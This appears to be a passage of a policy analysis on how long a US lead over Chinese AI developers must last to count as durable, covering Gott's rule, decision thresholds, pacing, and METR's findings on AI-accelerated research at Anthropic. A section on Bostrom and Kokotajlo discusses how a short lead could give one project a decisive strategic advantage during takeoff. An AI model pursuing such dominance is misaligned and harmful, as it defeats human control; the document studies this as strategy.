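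A simpler approach would be to predict how long a lead will last from how long it has lasted already. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a general rule of this kind. If something has lasted for a time *t*, the probability that it will last at least *Y* times as long again is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+Y}$$

According to *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age: A Critical Assessment*, by the physicist Carlton Caves, Gott thought of the rule in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that he was probably not seeing the Wall at a special moment in its history, so he gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later.

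For a lead that has lasted 18 months, the rule gives a 75% chance that it will last another six months and a 50% chance that it will last another 18. The 95% range for how much longer the lead will last is about two weeks to 58 years (1/39 to 39 times its present age). A range that wide is of little use for planning export controls or a pause.

The rule also has a weak foundation. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that someone who comes across a thing at a random moment is equally likely to be in the first or the second half of its life. But that is true only before the person learns its age. Afterwards, the prediction depends on how long things of that kind usually last. If *S*(*t*) is the proportion that last at least *t*, the correct formula is

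$$P = \frac{S\big((1+Y)\,t\big)}{S(t)}$$

This agrees with Gott's rule only if *S*(*t*) is proportional to 1/*t*, so that doubling the age always halves the proportion still going. Caves argues that this assumption is reasonable only when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scale. To illustrate this, he found six dogs more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

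AI leads do have time scales. Moonshot has been releasing a major model every six months, and most completed lags have been between four and nine months. Of the nine completed lags, including GPT-4's, seven lasted longer than five months but only one lasted longer than ten. Judging by these lags, a lead that is five months old has roughly a one-in-seven chance of lasting another five months, while Gott's rule gives one in two.

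That record doesn't show what happens after 18 months, because no lag has lasted that long. The causes of the lead still provide a time scale beyond that point, even though Gott's rule may look more attractive there. A lead that depends on chips can last until the follower has enough of them, however long the lead has already lasted. Caves recommends watching how a phenomenon develops, which is usually more informative than anything known beforehand, and measuring the lag repeatedly does this for a lead.

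### What counts as a generation

Product names are a poor way to decide when to measure the lag again. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and gained 24 points on the ECI. It took 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, and gained 17 points. A company that wanted to pass the test could also choose its model names to help it do so.

A generation could instead be a fixed step on the index. With eight-point steps measured from GPT-5's score of 150, the boundaries are 134, 142, 150 and 158. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, the first models to cross them were o1-mini in September 2024, o1 that December, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so the steps took about three, eight and eight and a half months. This definition counts only real progress at the frontier, but the crossing dates are sensitive to small changes in scores. GPT-5.4 Pro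 came out seven weeks before GPT-5.5 and missed 158 by less than a tenth of a point, with a confidence interval from 155 to 165. A crossing date could shift by months whenever Epoch AI refits the index, so the test has to specify an edition of the index in advance.

Training compute is an unreliable way to define a generation, because better methods keep changing how much capability developers get from it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and, much less certainly, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about three times as much. If a generation required ten times as much compute, the two would belong to the same generation. xAI's Grok 4, with about 24 times GPT-4's compute, would be a generation ahead of both, although it scored about three points below GPT-5. DeepSeek V4 Pro would not have reached GPT-4's level, since it took less than half as much compute, yet it scored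 24 points higher than GPT-4. Developers can't inflate compute by optimising for benchmarks, but they rarely publish the figure.

The simplest way to define a generation would be by a fixed interval, such as taking the best model every six months. Nobody can manipulate the dates, and they don't depend on any index. But the same model can be counted twice if no better one is released in between. GPT-4 was the best model in both April and October 2023, and counting it as two generations would have made one long lead look like a repeated success.

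The best compromise is probably to start a new generation only when the frontier has risen by eight index points and at least six months have passed. That would put o1-mini and o1 in the same generation, which makes sense because both came from OpenAI's work on reasoning models.

### Thirty months for an answer

Repeated readings take a long time. If each of *n* generations must go unmatched for *L* months, and a new one begins every *s* months, the last result arrives after

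$$(n-1)\,s + L$$

months. For three generations six months apart and a threshold of 18 months, that is 30 months. At 14 points a year, the frontier would rise by 35 points in that time, considerably more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Ruling out a durable lead is much quicker than confirming one. Under a rule that requires three successes, one failure ends the test. If followers keep matching American models after about seven months, the first model will fail at about that point.

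The 30-month test also saves time by letting the readings overlap. From the twelfth month to the eighteenth, all three models are unmatched, so a single delay at the follower could help all of them pass. Measuring the lags one after another would make the readings more independent, but the test would take 54 months.

Even a 30-month test may be too long. In the scenario that Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, a leader moving at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A test that began at the start of that period would finish a year after it ended.

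Lowering the threshold is the most obvious way to get a quicker answer. If each model had to stand for only six months, the test would take 18 months. But six of the nine completed lags were longer than six months, so leads like the recent ones would often pass. The test might show that the present lead was continuing, but it could hardly distinguish it from a much longer one.

Another option is to compare how fast the two sides are advancing, which takes only a few releases. If the capability gap is growing, the lag will probably grow too. But a shrinking gap can be misleading, since under Gan's law a leader can slow down enough to shrink the gap without ever being overtaken. Measuring speed in index points also brings back the problem that equal distances on the index don't represent equal differences in capability.

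Estimating the catch-up time would give an earlier warning if the follower obtained more chips. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, but only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. This difference would not show up in the lag until the follower had used its chips to train new models. But the calculation requires separate figures for the follower's own research and for diffusion, and nobody has measured either.

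We also need to check any substitute against the outcome it is supposed to predict. Doctors can trust an early sign of recovery once they have seen enough patients show it and then recover. No lag in the AI record has reached 18 months, so nobody can yet look back and see which early signs came before a lag that long.

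## Why eighteen months rather than six or thirty-six?

No eighteen-month lag is on record, so anyone who proposes that threshold has to derive it some other way. They could use the longest lag that proved temporary, how long a lead must last to serve its purpose, or the consequences of misjudging a lead. Depending on the inputs, these methods give thresholds from a few months to more than three years.

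### The longest lag that later shrank

China took 14 months to match GPT-4, but eight months later its lag had fallen to about four months. Under a threshold below 14 months, that temporary lead would have counted as durable. Current estimates of a lag can be off by three or four months, so allowing for that error raises the threshold to 17 or 18 months.

This derivation is a reconstruction. The eighteen-month figure has no known published source, and the argument rests on a single lag. Choosing a different case changes the answer a lot:

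| Longest temporary lead | Length in months | Threshold in months |
|---|---|---|
| o3, matched by a Chinese model | 9 | 12–13 |
| GPT-4, matched by a Chinese model | 14 | 17–18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, matched by an open-weight model | 17 | 20–21 |
| GPT-4, counted from the end of its training | 21 | 24–25 |
| Intel's FinFET transistors, matched by Samsung | 36 | 39–40 |

There are arguments for each row. Someone could leave out GPT-4 because Chinese developers were only starting out in 2023, which would make o3's nine months the longest lag. Someone who thinks Intel is the best precedent would want more than three years. The argument for the fourth row is the weakest, since Chinese developers also finish their models some time before releasing them.

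The margin for error is also debatable, because both GPT-4's lag and any new lag we compare with it have errors. If the two errors are independent and about three and a half months each, the error in the difference is about five months (the square root of 3.5² + 3.5²), which makes the threshold 19 months.

A new lag could also break the record by luck. If nothing about the competition has changed, the next lag is equally likely to rank anywhere by length among the ten, so it has a one-in-ten chance of being longer than all nine completed ones. But only six Chinese models ended those nine lags, so the lags aren't all independent and the true chance is nearer one in seven. The margin for error reduces that chance but doesn't remove it. A longer temporary lag would also raise the threshold, while no number of short ones could lower it.

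### The time a lead has to buy

Policymakers usually want a lead so that they can use the time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. A lead used for pacing therefore has to cover the extra time the leader takes to reach that level.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei adds that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead.

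If Chinese developers keep their present speed, that limit is easy to calculate. Suppose the critical level is 12 months away at full speed. A leader that drops to half speed reaches it in 24 months, so the slowdown adds 12 months. A follower seven months behind reaches it in 19 months, five months before the leader. A follower 18 months behind reaches it in 30 months, six months after the leader.

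In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, and argues for slowing down instead. But a slowdown that delays the leader by a year uses up a year of its lead, just as stopping for a year and then resuming at full speed would.

An extra year or two therefore requires a lead of more than 12 to 24 months. Anthropic's policy paper from four months earlier gives the same range, although it does not derive it this way. An eighteen-month lead is in the middle of that range and would provide up to a year and a half of extra time.

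Gan's model gives a rough idea of what the extra months might achieve. In his main scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and each month of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 8%. The table assumes that the leader pauses just after AI has automated machine learning engineering, does safety research during the pause, and then continues at full speed:

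| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe, starting from 75% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 57% | 16% |
| 12 months | 40% | 10% |
| 18 months | 27% | 6% |
| 24 months | 18% | 4% |
| 36 months | 8% | 2% |

Gan borrowed the 75% and the 40% as illustrative inputs, and the other figures in the middle column follow from his formulas. The last column applies the same rate of learning to a lower starting risk that he also considers. In the middle column, the first 18 months of pause cut the risk by 48 percentage points and the next 18 by only 19. That is some reason to prefer eighteen months to thirty-six, but the remaining 27% is still an enormous risk. Reducing the risk to 10% would take about 33 months if it started at 75% and about 12 if it started at 25%. The time needed depends mostly on how dangerous AI is, which is what people disagree about most.

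These figures also leave out the follower, which may be less careful. Gan finds that when the follower keeps racing, some rules that lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe raise the chance of one worldwide. These rules slow the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

Other purposes need different amounts of time. Two countries that agree to pause each need time to respond if the other secretly goes ahead. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring once that time falls below 6.9 months. This happens 18.9 months into the pause, because computing power keeps growing and makes a secret advance faster. If monitoring cost half as much, it would happen after 31.8 months. The 18.9-month figure is how long such an agreement could last, so it doesn't support an eighteen-month threshold for a lead.

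Some plans need more time than any lead is likely to provide. In Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan analyses, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. To pause that long alone, a country would need a lead of up to five years, so the plan relies on an agreement.

A threshold based on need is easier to defend than one based on the historical record, because it has a stated purpose. But it only sets how long the lead must be, and a country that is 18 months ahead today could still lose its lead halfway through the slowdown.

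### The cost of being wrong

Decision theory offers a way to deal with that uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that the lead is durable, *C* the cost of calling a transient lead durable, and *M* the cost of missing a durable one. Calling the lead durable has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and declining to do so has an expected cost of *pM*. The first is smaller when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+M}$$

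If falsely calling a lead durable is four times as harmful as missing a durable one, we should call a lead durable only when the probability that it is durable is above 80%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If missing a durable lead is four times as harmful, the threshold is 20%.

People disagree about whether it is worse to overestimate how long a lead will last or to underestimate it. President Trump opposes slowing down and has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Someone with that view will see great harm in overestimating a lead, because the country could slow down and lose. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI will worry more about racing when there was time to be careful. The two could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the lead is long enough.

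The harm from a wrong judgment also depends on the decision. A developer that delays a model for a month can change its mind, so it can act on weaker evidence. A government can't take back chips that it has allowed a rival to buy, so it should ask for stronger evidence before deciding that its lead is safe enough to allow the sale.

Turning the bar into months takes two more assumptions. Suppose that durable leads always reach the threshold, and that half of the remaining transient leads end every *h* months. The odds that a lead is durable then double every *h* months that it lasts. If *q* is the probability of durability before any measurement, the lead passes the bar once it has lasted

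$$L = h \times \log_2\left(\frac{C}{M}\times\frac{1-q}{q}\right)$$

months. The median completed lag has been about seven months, so *h* = 7 is a reasonable starting point. It gives these thresholds for a single lag:

| Probability of durability before measuring | Both mistakes equally costly | False claim four times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 months | 36 months |
| 30% | 9 months | 23 months |
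| 50% | 0 months | 14 months |

The zero means someone who starts at 50% already meets the threshold. Someone who starts at 10% and thinks a false claim is four times as bad needs to see a single lag of 36 months.

Several shorter lags can provide the same evidence as one long lag, and sooner. If they are independent, two lags of 18 months or three of 12 raise the odds that a lead is durable as much as one of 36. But lags in successive generations overlap and often share causes, so three of them might provide only as much evidence as two independent ones. In that case, each of the three would have to last 18 months to match one lag of 36.

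This is probably the best argument for the standard of eighteen months across several generations, since it explains both parts. It is far from a proof, because nobody has measured the inputs. If half of the remaining transient leads ended every five months instead of seven, the threshold would be 13 months. The seven-month figure may well be too high, since it implies that about three of the nine completed lags would have lasted more than ten months, and only one did.

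A longer threshold also delays the answer. The three-generation test takes 30 months with an eighteen-month threshold, but would take 48 with a threshold of 36. By then, a government would probably have made its important decisions about AI. A six-month threshold would give a quicker answer, but most of the recent lags would have exceeded it.

### The standards that companies and governments use

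Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months for several reasons. In its favoured scenario, American developers make major advances in 2028 that China doesn't match until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules for the technology. A close race would pressure developers to release models before testing them properly, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects a large lead to give Washington more influence over Beijing in talks on AI safety.

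All of these are reasons to want a long lead, but none explains why it should be 12 to 24 months rather than, say, nine or 30. The paper does not estimate how long it takes to write rules or negotiate with Beijing, but it does have some evidence about cyber defence. In one month with access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as in their average month, and more than in all of 2025. If other software companies could work that fast, a lead of a few months might be enough to repair the most important programs. Passing a law or negotiating a treaty would usually take much longer.

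Anthropic has also used a vaguer standard. Its February 2026 safety policy makes a pause depend on a "significant lead" over competitors but doesn't define that lead in months.

American chip policy used to have something closer to a threshold. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He said this was no longer enough and that the country must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Amodei takes a similar position on AI in the essay that Qian quotes, where he wants the lead of democracies over autocracies to be "as large as possible". No lead can satisfy that standard, because any lead could be larger. It may be a sensible goal for export controls, but a government can't use it to decide when it is far enough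 ahead to slow down.

In chip policy, eighteen months has described the gap between two products. When the US government decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, news reports described the chip as roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best. That doesn't mean a Chinese developer using H200s would build models 18 months behind American ones.

A developer can make up for older chips by using more of them. If an older chip does half as much work as the newest one, a developer with twice as many chips as its rival has the same computing power, though it pays more for electricity and has more trouble connecting them. With equal numbers of chips, it has half the computing power, which would put it only about three months behind at the rate that fits the Institute for Progress's estimate. A severe shortage of chips would set it back much further. The number of chips a country can get therefore matters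 at least as much as their age.

### Would any number reassure policymakers?

Qian doubts that measurements will settle the argument. "Numbers are useful, but they don't drive decisions," she writes. People who expect China to win despite its lag on benchmarks give other reasons, which Qian calls the "but China" bundle.

One reason people worry about China is its electricity supply. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that power can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Another reason is talent. Some well-known researchers have gone back to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. A longer lag in China's models won't reassure people who worry for reasons like these. Qian expects "get ahead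 first" to remain an argument against regulating the pace of AI, however far ahead the United States gets.

She is probably right about much of the public debate, and standards like "as large as possible" are evidence for her view. But a threshold could be useful even if it reassures nobody. If officials commit to eighteen months and then ask for thirty-six once the lead reaches eighteen, everyone can see that they changed the standard and ask why. Without a number, they could keep asking for a longer lead and never have to explain the change. A threshold also limits people who want to slow down, since they can't call a seven-month lead sufficient after agreeing that it takes eighteen.

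*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) raises a different problem, that the size of a lead may be a poor measure of what one country can do to another. Its example is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems could neither detect nor counter. Such a system would be dangerous whatever the countries' positions on a general leaderboard. So a country could have an eighteen-month lead on an index and still be seriously weak in cyber defence. Anyone who bases the threshold on a particular need should therefore measure the lead in the relevant capability.

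Bauschard also argues that a very large lead could be dangerous. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI with human-level general abilities, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Nobody knows how likely this is or how large a lead would provoke it, but it is a reason not to assume that thirty-six months would be safer than eighteen. The decision rule above leaves out this danger because it includes only the harm from misjudging a lead.

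### The lead during a slowdown

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, who blocks the wind. If American developers held back their new models for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change.

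This could greatly reduce the lead that a slowdown requires. In the earlier example, a leader at half speed took 24 months to reach the critical level, and a follower seven months behind overtook it. If the follower instead slows down half as much as the leader, to three-quarters of its normal speed, it needs a little over 25 months and arrives about a month after the leader. A seven-month lead would then be just enough for the leader to take an extra year and still arrive first.

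ChinaTalk adds that American developers could give up much of their computing power and lose less ground than one might expect. In Gan's model, for example, a developer that cuts its research computing power by three-quarters still progresses at half its former speed.

If ChinaTalk is right, a decision to slow down should depend on the lag that would exist during the slowdown, which may differ greatly from today's. But nobody can measure that lag, because nobody has seen a deliberate American slowdown. Chinese developers might respond to one by doing more of their own research or hiring people who know how the unreleased models work. A government that relied on ChinaTalk's estimate and turned out to be wrong might notice only after its lead had gone. The reasonable course is to use today's lag to judge whether the lead is durable, and to treat the estimate as a reason why a shorter lead might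 be enough. A short slowdown would also provide evidence by showing whether Chinese progress slowed too.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, and that its research lead of a few months is the wrong thing to rely on. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. An American lab that gave up part of its lead to work on safety could then match China's speed with a fraction of its own computing power, or rebuild its lead.

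The 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. This is a plausible guess, but both results depend on it. If speed rose only with the cube root, the same advantage would make research about 1.5 times as fast.

Parrack also warns about theft, which could wipe out a thirty-six-month lead as suddenly as a six-month one, so a high threshold can't make up for poor security. It would make more sense to require a minimum level of security in addition to the lag. Parrack sees time to improve security as one of the benefits of slowing down.

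### Who proposes the numbers

Several people and companies that talk about thresholds would gain or lose money depending on where they are set. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell its shares to the public while its chief executive proposes rules for the industry. A government that adopted 12 to 24 months as its goal would have a reason to keep tightening export controls and measures against distillation, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A high threshold would also give any American developer a reason not to slow down yet.

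The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues instead that regulating the pace of AI would protect Anthropic from smaller rivals by imposing costs that only large companies can afford. On this view, Anthropic would benefit if the government decided that the lead was already long enough to allow regulation. Chip companies have a clearer interest in a low threshold, because a government that thinks its lead is safe is more likely to let them sell to China.

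Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Even if that is so, neither those sacrifices nor the company's interests establish whether 12 to 24 months is the right range. Anthropic could answer much of the suspicion by publishing the calculation behind its range, including its estimates of how long each task will take and how likely the lead is to last, so that people with different interests could check it.

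## Does a number of months keep its meaning when progress speeds up?

An eighteen-month lead is larger when the leader is improving quickly, because the follower has more progress to make up. The difference is easy to calculate with METR's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model completes it half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model. In May 2026 METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

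If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead can handle tasks

$$2^{L/d}$$

times as long as the follower can. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. AISI estimated in May 2026 that it was doubling in a little over four, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024. The pace matters far more for a long lead than for a short one:

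| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times | 5.3 times |
| 18 months | 6 times | 23 times | 71 times |

An eighteen-month lead is about 2.6 doublings when the doubling time is seven months, but the leader makes that much progress in just over ten months when the doubling time is four. China's record on the ECI shows the same mismatch between months and capability to a lesser degree, since its longest lag in months coincided with one of the smallest gaps in points.

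A model that handles tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as useful, though, and the horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. At 80% success, Opus 4.5's horizon fell to 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark tasks are also much tidier than real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the horizon for real research tasks at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, a lead in months matters less in practice than the table suggests. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, where the evidence for acceleration is strongest.

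### Can a short lead be decisive?

Bostrom asks in *Superintelligence* whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world. His answer depends on how the leading project's lead over its rivals compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before a rival a few months behind has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together and none is likely to get far enough ahead. A takeoff of months or a few years could go either way. On this view, an eighteen-month lead is huge if the takeoff lasts two months but small if it lasts ten years.

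Gan's main scenario has an 18-month takeoff, but progress accelerates so much that the second half of the capability gain takes only about three months. His equations imply that if neither side slows down, the follower's lag falls from six months to just under five by the end. Over the same period, the capability gap grows elevenfold, and when the leader finishes, the follower has covered only about 36% of the distance. An observer who tracked only the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up.

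Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a short lead could be decisive even in a takeoff that lasted years. In a 2021 review, he wrote that one of the post's key arguments had an important flaw and recommended leaving the post out of a collection of the year's best. But he defended an improved version of the argument, suggesting that for much of history even a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to take over the world, but that since the Industrial Revolution it may have been. If the required lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a takeoff 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution. Leads of that length are fairly common. Kokotajlo thought that a company might keep one for long enough, because it can hoard its discoveries and spies would have only a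 few years to steal them.

Faster progress may also mean faster copying. If AI made research and copying ten times as fast, a three-year lead would shrink to less than four months but cover the same amount of technology as before. The lead becomes more valuable only if frontier research speeds up more than copying does. Better AI should help followers work out faster how the leader trained its model. Building a chip factory will speed up less, and a follower that needs access to the leader's model will still have to wait for its release.

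Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) challenges the idea that a leader could go through takeoff alone. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, people will have built slightly weaker ones that are already changing it, so the leader would face rivals with powerful AI of their own.

A country also has to turn its lead in AI into power over others. The American nuclear monopoly brought no lasting control over the Soviet Union, although the United States never made full use of it. Anthropic expects armed forces to start using new AI capabilities in weeks rather than years, for tasks such as finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms. That is plausible when the weapon is mostly software, but much less so when a country first has to build the drones.

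Despite these replies, Bostrom's comparison between lag and takeoff still seems right to me on one point, that nobody can tell how much a lead in months is worth without a forecast of how fast the leader will move.

### How AI research could widen a lead

The leader could pull away if better AI makes AI research faster, which is how Anthropic expects an advantage in computing power to compound. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break this process into steps. AI helps researchers find better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same computing power, and the more capable AI helps to find the next improvements. They describe each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating without any extra people or chips if

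$$s + r \times c > 1$$

Here *s* is the effect of existing algorithms on the pace of further improvements, *r* is the effect of AI capability on that pace, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on capability. If ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, *s* is low and the other two effects have to be stronger.

In their rough calibration, the acceleration sustains itself only if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this effect has been growing. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and they found no data on how much computing power developers spend on running AI for research.

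A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can widen a lead even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. If each point of capability raises research output by 9%, a leader eight points ahead would get about twice as much research as the follower from the same staff and chips (1.09⁸ ≈ 2). At 15% a point, it would get about three times as much. This assumes that each side uses only its own models. A follower that can use the leader's released models gets some of the same help, so the leader's advantage depends on how far its internal models are ahead of the best model the follower can use.

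Diminishing returns could limit the effect. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. Training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times cheaper, and it could never become more than twice as cheap unless the other stage improved too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce growth spurts, in which AI speeds up the parts of research it is good at until the remaining parts limit overall progress.

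Limited computing power could slow the leader in the same way, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. But a shortage of chips for experiments would slow a follower with fewer chips even more, so it would not necessarily help the follower catch up.

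The spread of improvements between developers is more likely to offset the leader's advantage. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several developers and finds that sharing improvements can make the whole field's progress self-amplifying even when no single developer's progress would be self-amplifying alone. Every developer would then speed up, and the leader's advantage would not necessarily grow.

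### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

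METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic employees said that AI mostly assists researchers and does little research entirely on its own.

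Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. A doubling could also overstate the change because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

Including unreleased models also makes a difference. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits it well. Whether the faster pace lasts matters for durability because diffusion gradually reduces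 the extra lead from a single jump, whereas a leader that stays faster can keep a larger gap.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The redactions are a reasonable way to limit diffusion, but they leave the public relying on METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

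Anthropic's own measures are harder to interpret. *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, much closer to METR's estimate.

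Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for acceleration itself, which is progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

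AI can speed up research a great deal without each improvement leading to an even faster one, so a doubled pace is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop cannot yet sustain itself. METR studied only Anthropic, so its result does not establish that the lead over China is growing. That also depends on how much Chinese developers have sped up over the same period.

### Points, doublings or revised months

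A threshold meant to represent a fixed amount of progress could be stated in ECI points. Eighteen months at 15 points a year is about 22 points, and that gap would stay the same whatever the pace. Evaluators could also check it as soon as they had scores for both models, without waiting to see when the follower caught up. But few officials would know what 22 points meant, and the units change between editions of the index. A threshold in points would also be impossible to compare with leads in chips or nuclear weapons.

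Doublings of the time horizon are easier to picture but hard to measure. A threshold of 2.6 doublings would require the leader's models to handle tasks six times as long as the follower's. METR does not trust its measurements above 16 hours, so it could confirm such a lead only if the follower's horizon were below about 2.7 hours. If the follower were at the level of Opus 4.5, the leader would need a horizon of almost 29 hours. The threshold would also have to specify a success rate, because a lead at 50% success can disappear at 80%.

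A threshold in months is the easiest to understand, and a government could revise it on a fixed schedule, for example every January, with a formula chosen in advance:

$$\text{new threshold} = 18 \times \frac{\text{reference pace}}{\text{current pace}}$$

METR's estimates for Anthropic show how much the answer would depend on the measured pace:

| Speed-up | Basis | Revised threshold |
|---|---|---|
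| 1.1 times | Lowest estimate | 16 months |
| 1.4 times | Including other developers' models | 13 months |
| 1.9 times | Anthropic's version of the ECI | 9.5 months |
| 2.9 times | Highest estimate | 6 months |

For a lead between countries, the pace of the whole frontier is more relevant than one company's pace, which favours a threshold closer to 13 months than to nine. A fixed schedule would stop officials from changing the threshold whenever a new model alarmed them, but people would still argue about the pace. Comparing years would also be harder, because a ten-month lead could fail the test one year and pass it the next without having grown. Publishing the gap in points alongside the threshold would show what had changed.

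Whether to revise the threshold depends on what the lead is for. A shorter lead may be enough to stay ahead in cyber defence when each month brings more progress. But faster AI progress does not make passing a law or negotiating a treaty much quicker. Safety research falls in between, because AI may speed it up too, though nobody has measured whether it keeps pace with capability research. The revised threshold should therefore never fall below the time the task needs. If a treaty takes a year to negotiate, a lead of nine and a half months is too short, even if it represents a large gap in capability.

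## How can the test be written so that it can fail, and what does it say now?

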